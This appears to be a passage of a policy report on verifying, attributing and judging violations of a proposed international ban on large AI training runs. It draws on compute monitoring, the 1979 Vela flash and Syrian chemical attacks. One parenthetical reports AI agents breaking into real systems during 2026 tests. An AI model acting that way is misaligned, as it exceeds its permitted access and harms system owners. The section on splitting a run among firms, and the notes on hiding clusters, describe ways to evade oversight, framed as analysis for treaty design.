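| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 150 MW | A large campus with heavy power lines |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling plant too big for the building |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
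| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 0.15 MW | A 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals from campaigners and researchers for outright bans on training runs, starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A draft treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 1,000 chips could reach in 33 days. Satellites alone could not verify compliance with that limit, and the draft relies mainly on moving chips into monitored facilities.

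A developer may not need to hide a building, because a training run could use part of a shared site. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming tools, all use Colossus 2. At the assumed speed, the whole site could do 10^26 FLOP in three days, or a tenth of it could do so in about a month while the rest did other work. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest had 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the cluster in this example would have been the biggest in the world then.

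### Compute as a weakening proxy

An observer who knew exactly how much compute went into a model still could not be sure what it could do. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it at many useful tasks such as coding.

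Epoch attributes the ability to get the same performance with less compute to a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in post-training the developer refines it for particular kinds of work. Most developers used to use about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more post-training productively by teaching models to reason through problems at length. Epoch estimates very roughly that this gives the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, by contrast, used far more compute than most leading models but did not clearly outperform them.

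DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, surprised people for a similar reason. DeepSeek had built it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American frontier models required, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. Their public surprise is imperfect evidence of what intelligence agencies knew. Still, outsiders learned how good R1 was because DeepSeek released it, and they might have learned much later if the company had kept it for internal use.

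But followers may find it easier than leaders to make progress with little compute. The Institute for Progress study estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, while the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes much of this to distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, sometimes a competitor's. China rejects American accusations that its developers do this maliciously. Distillation requires a larger model to exist already, so a government or company that wanted to reach superintelligence first might still need the largest clusters. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to bigger runs once it had learned to use the extra compute, and thinks that total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Compute is therefore still some guide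 to who could be first, but a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

Distillation also makes it unclear which compute to count. Epoch asks whether the compute used to train a large model should count towards a smaller one trained on its outputs. If it doesn't, a developer can split the work between two models and keep each below a compute limit.

For closed models, whose developers keep the training details secret, outsiders have to estimate the compute as well. It is unclear whether anyone has a sound estimate for a closed frontier model of 2026. Epoch's comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 dates from September 2025, and its data-centre pages for 2026 estimate the capacity of sites, which only loosely indicates how much compute any one model used. At the speed assumed earlier, Colossus 2 could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, but outsiders can't see whether a model used the whole site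 or a twentieth of it. They also can't assume that the final training run used most of a developer's compute, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

### Arnold's four problems

Arnold, a political scientist, uses DeepSeek-R1 as evidence against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the scheme of deterrence by sabotage. He argues that the United States and China can't observe each other's progress well enough for it to work. He gives four reasons:

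- Chips, compute and data centres are incomplete proxies, since a new algorithm, architecture or way of learning from less data could matter as much.
- Progress may come in bursts, so that a breakthrough happens before a rival can detect it and respond.
- Development is spread over many companies and sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models in the United States alone.
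- Spying can itself cause escalation, because an agent who is monitoring a rival's progress could also be stealing the means to catch up.

Observers can therefore err in both directions. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud service. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new architecture and China gets superintelligence first. He fears that a government unsure which error it was making might attack early, because it could lose everything by acting too late.

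The largest AI training projects are hard to hide because they use so much power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that a single H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a large cluster needs transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. It considers it unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried lines. But a government determined to hide a cluster could power it without a grid connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some aircraft carriers' reactors can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that concealing a cluster of that size would be difficult but cannot be ruled out.

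This reply answers Arnold's worry about speed better than his worry about proxies. Horinger took 20 months from cleared land to a working building, which gave outsiders plenty of warning that Huawei would have the capacity. Once a site is running, though, its owner can start a new training run without changing anything visible, and the warning shrinks to the length of the run or disappears.

Arnold's problems also affect stigma differently than sabotage. A government that wrongly condemns a cloud project can withdraw the charge, though it would lose some credibility, but it can't undo an attack on a data centre. The escalation problem is smaller too, as long as the evidence comes from satellites. Buying commercial images doesn't involve stealing algorithms, and sceptics can buy the same images and recount the fans. Nobody could do the same with whatever evidence Washington held back on Lop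 Nur. Evidence about an algorithm, a model's abilities or its use inside the company would mostly have to come from a spy, a leak or a whistleblower, and a government that published it might expose the source. The evidence that is easiest to turn into common knowledge is therefore the least useful for judging whether a developer is making a bid for superintelligence.

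## Attribution: establishing who did it, and convincing others

A satellite photograph of a data centre at least comes with an address, even if nobody outside knows what the computers are doing. Other evidence shows that something forbidden happened and leaves open who did it. Naming the violator takes three different kinds of work:

- Technical attribution: investigators use physical traces, records and witnesses to work out who carried out the act.
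- Legal attribution: lawyers decide whose act it was. When an air force pilot drops a banned weapon, international law treats that as an act of the state, even if the pilot exceeded his orders. The rules are harder to apply when a private company did the work.
- Political attribution: governments decide whether to name a culprit in public, and other governments and their citizens decide whether to believe them.

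Stigma depends most directly on political attribution, which governments can withhold when the evidence is strong or offer when it is weak.

### A flash without a culprit

Early on 22 September 1979 an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash of light somewhere over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because the fireball dims as its expanding shock front turns opaque, then brightens again as the front cools and lets light out from the hotter interior. According to Wright and De Geer's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), natural events might match either the brightness or the timing of this signal, but not both. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Double Flash* (2019) reports that known nuclear tests had caused all 41 double flashes the Vela satellites had recorded before.

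The US government's experts disagreed almost from the start. In October 1979 a panel of scientists working for the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. One member, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote that he would bet two to one that there had been a test. The CIA put the probability at more than 90 percent. The White House appointed its own panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT. Garwin joined it and changed his mind, and in 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not" from a nuclear explosion.

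The Ruina panel doubted that the event was a nuclear explosion mainly because the readings from the satellite's two light sensors didn't match. The sensors differed in sensitivity, but their readings of a distant source should have kept a fixed relationship. The readings did so during the first flash but drifted apart during the second, which suggested a source close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and that the debris had reflected sunlight into the sensors. Wright and De Geer reply that the readings also drifted apart in every confirmed explosion, though later in the flash, and that the panel had cut off its 12 comparison signals at the point where this began. They also calculate that most of the collision debris would have flown away from the sensors' field of view. That makes the meteoroid much less likely, but they still have to attribute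 the early drift to the satellite's ageing.

Other evidence was thin at first. Two other Vela satellites detected nothing, perhaps because of cloud, and the air force took several days to send aircraft to look for fallout and found none. A report of radioactive rain in New Zealand turned out to be false. Then the Naval Research Laboratory traced a signal in underwater sound recordings to the area around the Prince Edward Islands, which belong to South Africa. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the Ruina report a "whitewash". In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2018), a companion to their earlier article, De Geer and Wright argue that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of some Australian sheep fits fallout from a small test on that day.

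Most of the evidence published since 1980 favours a test, but it has not ended the argument. Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, side with those who think it was a test, but call the debate "somewhat inconclusive". In 2019 they brought together a dozen former officials and scientists. Cohen and Burr report in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* that John Deutch, a former under secretary of energy, still thought that no test had taken place. The naval laboratory's report remains the most important missing document, because outside scientists have had to reconstruct its findings from letters and memoranda.

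None of the physical evidence identifies a state. The case against Israel rests on elimination, as Leonard Weiss, a former Senate staff member, explains in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A double-flash from the past and Israel’s nuclear arsenal* (2018). He argues that the five recognised nuclear powers had no need for a small secret test, that India, Pakistan and South Africa could not have carried one out there, and that Israel had both the ability and a motive. At the 2019 meeting the historian Anna-Mart van Wyk said that South Africa had enough enriched uranium for a test but no complete device, so it would have needed a partner. John Despres, a former CIA officer, disputed that South Africa had enough uranium, though he thought it had probably helped with logistics. NZ Herald's *Researchers radioactive Australian sheep bolster nuclear weapon test claim against Israel* (2018) reports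 that Israel has dismissed the claim that it was responsible.

An accuser therefore has to be right about both the explosion and the culprit. Suppose that if there was a test, there is an 80 percent chance (an invented figure) that Israel conducted it. Garwin's early odds would then imply a 53 percent chance that Israel was guilty, and the CIA's estimate would imply at least 72 percent. Someone who sided with the Ruina panel and put the chance of a test at 30 percent would reach only 24 percent.

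### Why Washington named nobody

President Carter wrote in his diary on the day of the flash that it was South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, "or nothing". By 27 February 1980 he wrote of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. His administration never said so publicly. Burr and Cohen describe what it stood to lose, since Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months before the flash and American law would have called for sanctions against a violator. Weiss recalls a senior State Department official telling him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept saying there had been a test.

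People still dispute whether the Ruina panel was pressured. Richard Muller, a panel member, took the suggestion as an insult. Despres thought pressure was unnecessary because the standard of proof for acting was already far higher than the intelligence could meet, which suited everyone. The White House had limited the panel to the technical question of whether the signal could have a natural cause. Alden Mullins, a weapons-laboratory analyst, remembers asking Ruina years later why the panel had not assigned probabilities to all the explanations, and Ruina answering that his job had been to look for an alternative to a nuclear explosion. (Muller said Ruina was not speaking for the rest of the panel.) A panel with that task was likely to cast doubt on whether there had been an explosion, and that doubt let the government avoid asking who was responsible.

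Suspicion first fell on South Africa. It was the only state in the region close to building a bomb, and much of the world already treated it as a pariah because of apartheid, whereas American officials avoided discussing Israel's nuclear programme even among themselves. But specialists in nuclear intelligence knew that South Africa probably lacked the expertise to build such a small device. Public condemnation in the first weeks after the flash might well have fallen on the wrong state, or only on the junior partner.

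The law would have been fairly simple by comparison. Israel, South Africa and the United States had joined the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which also forbids taking part in someone else's test. But the treaty set up no organisation to investigate violations, so any accusation had to come from a government. Henry Sokolski (2019) writes in *How the 1979 Flash Might Test Us Yet* that American officials still cannot legally discuss the matter.

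Washington has been much more willing to make accusations about Lop Nur, although its published evidence there is also inconclusive. It seems to have required less proof against China because China is a rival and Israel is a partner.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, during the Syrian civil war, the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. UN investigators confirmed that sarin had been used but had no mandate to say who used it, and the Security Council could not agree on a process for identifying the attacker (*Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, E-International Relations). The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened to attack it, while Russia blamed the rebels. Without settling who was responsible, the two powers agreed that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans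 the weapons, and surrender its stockpile of 1,308 tonnes. Assad's government gave up the weapons but continued to deny using them.

Even the law on the Ghouta attack was uncertain. Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, points out that Syria had not yet joined the convention and that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers only wars between states. Neither treaty expressly prohibited the attack, yet governments condemned it more forcefully than any of the later attacks that plainly broke the convention.

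New allegations, mostly about chlorine, followed in 2014. Syria could legally keep chlorine, which has many civilian uses, but the convention forbids using any chemical as a weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, sent a fact-finding mission that could establish whether an attack had taken place but could not assign blame. In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to assign blame. It investigated 10 of the more than 100 incidents reported to the fact-finding mission, and blamed the government for four and Islamic State for two.

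*Responses to Violations of the Norm Against Chemical Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2019) reports that the investigators identified particular helicopter flights, air bases and squadrons. Because a squadron is part of the state, this nearly settled the question of legal responsibility too. The investigators also blamed Islamic State for mustard-gas attacks, which made it harder to dismiss the mechanism as a tool of Assad's enemies, though the group could not be held responsible under the treaty because it was not a state.

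The Security Council had to renew the mechanism every year. In late 2017 Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed renewal three times, and the mechanism ended. Russia complained that the inspections were unprofessional, but the Arms Control Association thinks it really objected to their conclusions. The first veto came on 24 October, two days before the mechanism blamed the government for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, but in 2016 the mechanism had already blamed the government for chlorine attacks.

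In June 2018 the members of the convention voted to give the OPCW itself the power to identify perpetrators. No state has a veto in such votes, so Russia could oppose the decision but not block it. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team examines attacks that the fact-finding mission has confirmed, except those the joint mechanism had covered. The team has blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks with sarin or chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017, a chlorine attack at Saraqib in February 2018, and the chlorine attack that killed 43 people at Douma in April 2018. It attributed a 2015 mustard-gas attack at Marea to Islamic State.

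The team finds "reasonable grounds to believe" that somebody was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would use. That was enough for the treaty's members to act. In July 2020 the OPCW's council condemned the Ltamenah attacks and gave Syria 90 days to declare the rest of its weapons. Syria missed the deadline, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the member states suspended its voting rights, a step they had never taken before.

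Governments that wanted to act quickly did not wait for an official finding. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base within days of the Khan Shaykhun attack, about six months before the joint mechanism reported on it. Russia rejected the findings however detailed they became. Formal attribution probably mattered most to governments between these positions, which needed an impartial finding before they would vote to punish a fellow member.

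Assad fled to Russia in December 2024. The head of the OPCW visited Damascus in February 2025, and the new government promised to help find and destroy what remained of the chemical programme. The OPCW has said it wants to examine more than 100 places that may have been connected with the programme, far more than Assad's government had declared. The new rulers have an interest in blaming their predecessor, so their word alone would prove little. But they can open sites, archives and prisons to inspectors, who can then check old accusations against documents. Legal and political attribution can also differ. The attacks remain legally acts of the Syrian state, and the new government inherited the suspension, although some of its supporters were among the victims. The political disgrace falls mostly on Assad and his officers. French judges issued a warrant for his arrest over the 2013 attacks,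 but France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was a serving head of state when it was issued.

### Whether Syria produced a norm of attribution

*The CWC at 25*, a history of the convention's first quarter-century, claims that Syria changed the treaty itself. For most of that time the OPCW had mainly checked that states were destroying their stockpiles, and it could say at most that an attack had taken place. The article treats the 2018 vote as a turning point, when members added a new attribution norm, the expectation that the organisation will help identify whoever uses chemical weapons. It argues that the norm first had an effect outside Syria in the case of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who was poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in 2020. In October 2021, 45 states formally asked Russia to explain the poisoning, and 55 did so at a meeting later that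 year.

Some evidence in the article weakens this claim. Russia answered with a long compilation of documents that avoided the four questions it was asked, and an OPCW team that might have visited Russia never went. The convention has always allowed members to demand a surprise inspection or an investigation of alleged use, but none had requested either in 25 years. Russia and Syria rejected the 2018 mandate, and Iran objected that the treaty does not mention attribution. The 55 states that pressed Russia were fewer than a third of the 193 members. If a norm is a shared expectation, the evidence is stronger for a new institution with majority support than for a new norm accepted by the states most likely to be accused.

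### What a denial shows

Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, argued in 2013 that the Ghouta attack was, despite appearances, strengthening the taboo. Both sides in Syria denied using chemical weapons, which implied that no government wanting international acceptance could admit to it. In his view, a norm can survive violations, and its strength depends on how violators justify themselves and how others respond. He contrasted the outcry over Ghouta with the 1980s, when governments largely ignored Iraq's use of gas. He also noted that 100,000 deaths from ordinary weapons had not led any country to consider intervening in Syria.

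Masterson, writing after seven more years of attacks, judges a norm first by whether people obey it. Syria kept denying everything and dropping chlorine, while foreign condemnation weakened. Assassins killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader with a nerve agent in 2017, and others tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. She thinks the responses to these attacks were also too weak and that the norm has eroded. An article in E-International Relations questions Price's conclusion for a different reason. It argues that attention to Syria may distract from gases that police forces call non-lethal, which governments could normalise without having to deny anything. One such gas killed at least 125 hostages when Russian forces stormed a Moscow theatre in 2002.

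Price and Masterson are partly measuring different things. A denial is evidence that the speaker expects disapproval, but it is little evidence of whether he will stop. It is also imperfect evidence of expected disapproval. In 2013 the United States was threatening air strikes, so Assad had reason to deny the attack whether or not he cared about his reputation. The later denials are slightly better evidence because the threat of force was usually weaker, but they also gave Russia a position to defend in the Security Council.

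How much a violator gains from denial depends on attribution. While investigators have no power to name anyone, a government can use chemical weapons and keep much of its standing by denying it. Once they have named the squadron responsible, the denial persuades mainly the government's allies. Price, writing before any international body had formally blamed Assad's government, was right that denial does less damage than openly claiming a right to use sarin, because other governments could have cited that claim. But a government considering chemical weapons in 2018 could see that Syria had used them for years, denied it each time and still kept its vote at the OPCW.

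## Who answers for an AI system built by many firms

In Syria, investigators could name the squadrons that had carried out chemical attacks, which belonged to a state. If monitors proved that somebody had trained a forbidden AI model, they might find that a developer, its cloud host and a dozen suppliers had each done part of the work and could blame the others.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government decision when many officials contributed to it. People are ordinarily responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened without them (the causal test) and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional test). In a large organisation, a clerk may fail the causal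 test because a colleague would have done the same work. The director who signed the order may fail the volitional test because nobody told him what it would lead to.

One response is to blame whoever is at the top, and another is to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson rejects both, because they blame people who could have done nothing or excuse people who could. He keeps personal responsibility but accepts fewer excuses. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, goes through the common ones:

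- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible for something that somebody did.
- "I didn't know." Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive need not have foreseen a particular mistake, as long as she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.
- "I had no choice." Officials who say this usually had a choice, but disliked all the options.

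The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is also the standard defence of racing to superintelligence. Thompson's answer shows that a company or country that goes ahead is still responsible even if a rival is ready to do the same, but it doesn't show that stopping alone would be wise.

Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, investigators can identify everyone who made a mistake and still find that the damage far exceeds what those people can fairly be blamed for. He therefore proposes assigning responsibility in advance by naming people to monitor how an organisation works and correct its defects. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame, however many people contributed to the disaster.

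His example from the 2008 financial crisis also applies to AI. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, so an agency that gave honest low ratings could lose its clients. The US Senate adopted an amendment under which an independent board would have assigned an agency to each new security, but Congress dropped it from the final law. AI developers usually choose their own outside testers too, and a similar board could assign them instead.

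Thompson admits that appointing overseers adds to the number of people who share responsibility, and that somebody then has to oversee them. He sees a conflict between the independence and the knowledge that overseers need, because people who know an organisation well have often learned about it from friends inside. Overseers may also be unwilling to blame anyone. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to judge individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart.

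Other philosophers dispute how deep the problem goes. Philip Pettit argues that an organisation can be responsible for something even when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009) reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that both Pettit and Thompson reach their conclusions too quickly. Their objection has some force for AI, because a norm against bids for superintelligence forbids an act, and acts are easier to attribute to particular people than harms are. Thompson himself recommends describing outcomes narrowly. Thousands of people may have helped make a dangerous technology possible, but very few can approve a training run that occupies 100,000 chips for a month.

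### Who contributes to a frontier model

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies Thompson's problem to machine learning, where the work runs from formulating a problem to monitoring the finished model. Many companies are also involved. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 major model providers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, finding about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after removing those that rarely appeared. The true network is larger, since companies keep many deals private. Money and services often flow in circles rather than along a chain. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic and also sells it computing.

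Each contributor to a forbidden model would have something to deny:

| Contributor | What it supplies | What it could plausibly deny |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The design, the staff and the decision to train | Knowing beforehand how capable the model would become |
| Cloud host | Chips, buildings and power | Knowing what its customer was computing |
| Chip maker | Processors | Knowing who ended up with them |
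| Investors | Money | Having any say over a particular run |
| Data contractor | Text, examples and human ratings | Knowing which model would learn from them |
| Testing contractor | Evaluations of the model | Having the power to stop the run |
| Licensing government | Permits and grid connections | Having ordered the run, or knowing more than the application said |

Many of these denials could be true. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers keep what they know about risks confidential, that they may not realise they have created a risk, and that some risks arise only when several firms' products interact. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly redirect the blame. (This became a practical question in 2026, when AI agents broke into real systems during tests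 that involved outside contractors.)

Some of these denials are stronger than others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. By that standard the developer is most responsible. The cloud host is probably next, because it knows that one customer is using 100,000 chips and can switch them off. A chip maker contributes as much as anyone, but has little control once it has sold the chips. A testing contractor may know more about the model than the host does but be unable to stop anything, so its main responsibility would be to report what it found.

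Public blame is imprecise. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, firms suffer reputational damage from problems that began elsewhere in the supply chain. That is unfair to a firm that could not have known about the problem, but it gives a cloud host a reason to ask its largest customers what they are doing.

### Why a nuclear programme is simpler

Nuclear weapons programmes also involve many organizations. In the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs, DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. But the government ordered the work, paid for it, owned the bombs and decided to use them. Nobody had to identify the contractors to know that the United States had bombed Hiroshima. The government could not have avoided responsibility by blaming one of its departments either. As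 the United Nations explains in its edition of the international rules on state responsibility, a state cannot escape responsibility by dividing itself into separate legal bodies.

A closer nuclear parallel to a private AI project is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with technology for enriching uranium. In 2004 he confessed on television and said that his government had not authorised him. Many outsiders doubted this, but public condemnation still fell mostly on Khan, whom Pakistan's president pardoned. Private companies lead frontier AI development, so a government could routinely claim that it had not authorised a violation.

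### When a company's act is its government's

Lawyers judge that defence by the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up. Their starting point is that a state does not answer for private conduct merely because its citizens or companies are involved. There are three main exceptions:

- State organs: a ministry or a government laboratory acts for the state, just as an air force does. So does a company while it exercises governmental powers that the law has given it.
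- Direction or control: private conduct counts as the state's if the people concerned acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- Later adoption: a state that acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own becomes responsible for it to that extent.

The test for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for the crimes of the contras, rebels it supported in Nicaragua. As *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) summarises the judgment, it was not enough that the United States had financed, organised and equipped the rebels, selected their targets and planned operations. The United States was responsible for its own support, but it would have been responsible for the crimes only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the appeals chamber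 of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control". The International Law Commission noted that the tribunal was deciding a different question, that of individual criminal guilt.

A state may also answer for failing to act, under a duty that lawyers call due diligence. When a crowd seizes a foreign embassy, the host state isn't responsible for the crowd's actions, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. An accuser who relies on due diligence therefore alleges that the government let a violation happen, which is a lesser charge than committing the violation.

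Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more and obliges its members to prevent them on their territory. A private company then completes a prohibited run in its home country. If the government ordered the run, it was the state's act. If the government only bought the company's products and subsidised its data centres, the Nicaragua judgment suggests that the run was not the state's act. Even if the state owned the company, that would not make the run the state's act unless the government had used its ownership to bring it about.

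A licence would be more damaging to the government than a subsidy. The agency that issued it is a state organ, so the state would have approved what it had promised to prevent. If the government seized the finished model and used it, it would probably have adopted the training run as its own, but congratulating the company would hardly be enough. If the government knew nothing about the run, it could be accused only of lacking due diligence. A country that hosts hundreds of thousands of AI chips and never asks who uses them would struggle to rebut that accusation.

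Most of the evidence would be in contracts and classified files. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that a state could keep every record that international law might require and show none of them to its legislature or the public. To help a verifier tell whether a government had backed a company's violation, Baker and colleagues suggest reporting requirements. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation before an international inspector does. If it has a duty to report the violation and fails to, that failure is itself a violation, and is easier to prove than a secret order.

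Many people would blame China for a prohibited training run by a Chinese company without applying the court's test of effective control. But undecided governments could cite that test as a reason not to condemn China, much as the Carter administration relied on scientific doubt about the Vela flash.

### One run split among three firms

Suppose the same treaty is in force, with firms A and B in one country and firm C in another. Firm A trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sends the parameters to B. B continues the training with another 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sends the model to C, which trains it with a final 4 × 10^25. At the speed assumed earlier, each firm needs 40,000 H100s for 33 days. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the limit, though each firm has used less than half of what the treaty allows. Splitting the run also makes it harder to detect.

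Who violated the norm depends on what it forbids:

- If the limit applies to each firm's own work, nobody did.
- If it applies to all the compute in a model's history, A and B each passed on a lawful model, and only C broke the rule.
- If the norm forbids joining a plan to exceed the limit, every firm that knew of the plan broke it.

Thompson's causal test is easy to apply here. If any one firm is removed, the total falls to 8 × 10^25, which is below the line, so each firm's work was necessary. If a fourth firm did the same amount, the total would be 1.6 × 10^26, and each firm could truthfully say that the other three would have crossed the line without it. Thompson handles this case by asking whether an act would have been necessary if no other sufficient cause had been present. It is harder to establish what each firm knew, since B may honestly believe that C will use the model as it is.

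One remedy is joint liability, under which every participant answers for the whole. Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020), in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, propose this for states and international organisations that act in concert and cause a single, indivisible injury. Each must make full reparation unless its contribution was negligible, and whoever pays can then recover from the others. An accuser would need to catch only one participant. But the principles don't cover firms, and they require each participant to have breached an obligation of its own. They also exclude cases in which the only injury is the breach itself, which might be true of a secret training run that hasn't harmed anyone yet. Disgrace is also harder to share than compensation, because firm A could recover money from firm C but couldn't recover its own reputation that way.

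The treaty could instead place a duty on the party that assembles the model. Before continuing a model's training, a firm would have to find out how much compute the model had already used, and could not proceed if its own work would take the total over the limit. C could no longer plead ignorance, and outsiders would have one firm to condemn. But A and B could plan the whole scheme and leave the final stage to a shell company with no reputation to lose, or lie to an honest C about the model's history. War on the Rocks, which calls a distributed run "an accounting and attribution problem", suggests that national law should require laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators to keep tamper-evident records, and such records would protect an honest C.

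If host states were liable, responsibility would fall on governments, which can demand records from everyone on their territory. But A and B's government would have seen 8 × 10^25 FLOP and C's government 4 × 10^25, so both could honestly say that they had seen nothing unlawful. Under the 2001 Articles, a series of acts can be wrongful in aggregate, but the rule concerns a series by one state. A state is also responsible if it knowingly helps another state break the law. That rule covers only help to states, and in a commentary on aid to human rights abuses the Commission also looks for an intention to help. Nollkaemper and colleagues would find it enough that the helper "should have known".

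The duty on the assembler seems the best basis, if host states must also report smaller runs and tell each other when a partly trained model crosses a border. With a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the authorities would hear of all three stages. To build the same model without reporting anything, the conspirators would have to split it into at least 13 pieces. Involving more firms would make blame harder to divide, but it would also make a leak more likely. If each piece went to a different firm and each firm had a 5 percent chance of leaking the plan (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would rise from 14 percent with three firms to 49 percent with 13.

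### The reply that there are only a few suspects

A critic could say that this is too elaborate, because only a few well-known companies can train frontier models. The list of 36 providers that Cen and colleagues began with includes the image company Midjourney and several small developers, so fewer than 36 are at the frontier, even counting the Chinese developers it omits. Cen and colleagues also describe computing power, data and talent as highly concentrated.

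The number of chips a training run needs helps narrow down who could have carried it out when the run is very large, but helps little under a strict limit. If all of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips matched an H100, they could carry out about 200 month-long runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each using about 100,000 chips. They could carry out about 20,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each using about 1,000 chips. Few organisations have 100,000 chips to spare, but a great many could rent 1,000. Better algorithms will probably make chip requirements less useful for attribution by making smaller runs more dangerous.

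A short list of suspects also does little to show whether a government backed the company responsible. And the companies on the list are valuable to the governments that would have to accuse them, just as Israel was valuable to the United States in 1979.

A short list of suspects lets the innocent clear themselves. If monitors knew that one of ten companies had broken the limit, the other nine would have a strong reason to open their records. Refusing would not prove guilt, just as China's secrecy about its Lop Nur test site did not, but most of the suspicion would fall on a company that refused. This works only if the ten are the only candidates, and an undiscovered cluster of 100,000 chips would be enough to add another.

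## Intent: how much blame depends on what the violator meant to do

A government that can no longer deny an act, or pass it off as somebody else's, can still claim that it meant no wrong. Criminal lawyers distinguish several degrees of intent. Suppose that scientists detonate the chemical explosive in a warhead and get a nuclear explosion:

- Purpose: they did it in order to get a nuclear explosion.
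- Knowledge: they wanted something else, such as data on the chemical explosive, but were practically certain that a nuclear explosion would follow.
- Recklessness: they knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason.
- Accident: they took reasonable care and had no reason to expect a nuclear explosion.

In cases of negligence, which falls between recklessness and accident, the scientists did not know of the risk but should have. If intent includes whatever an actor knowingly accepted, it covers purpose and knowledge, and arguably recklessness.

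An actor's immediate intention can also differ from its further aim. Scientists who intend to cause a nuclear explosion may want it for building a weapon or for digging a canal. A government that says the act was an accident has to admit incompetence, but one that says it had a good purpose can admit the act and even be proud of it.

### Belief, desire and outcome

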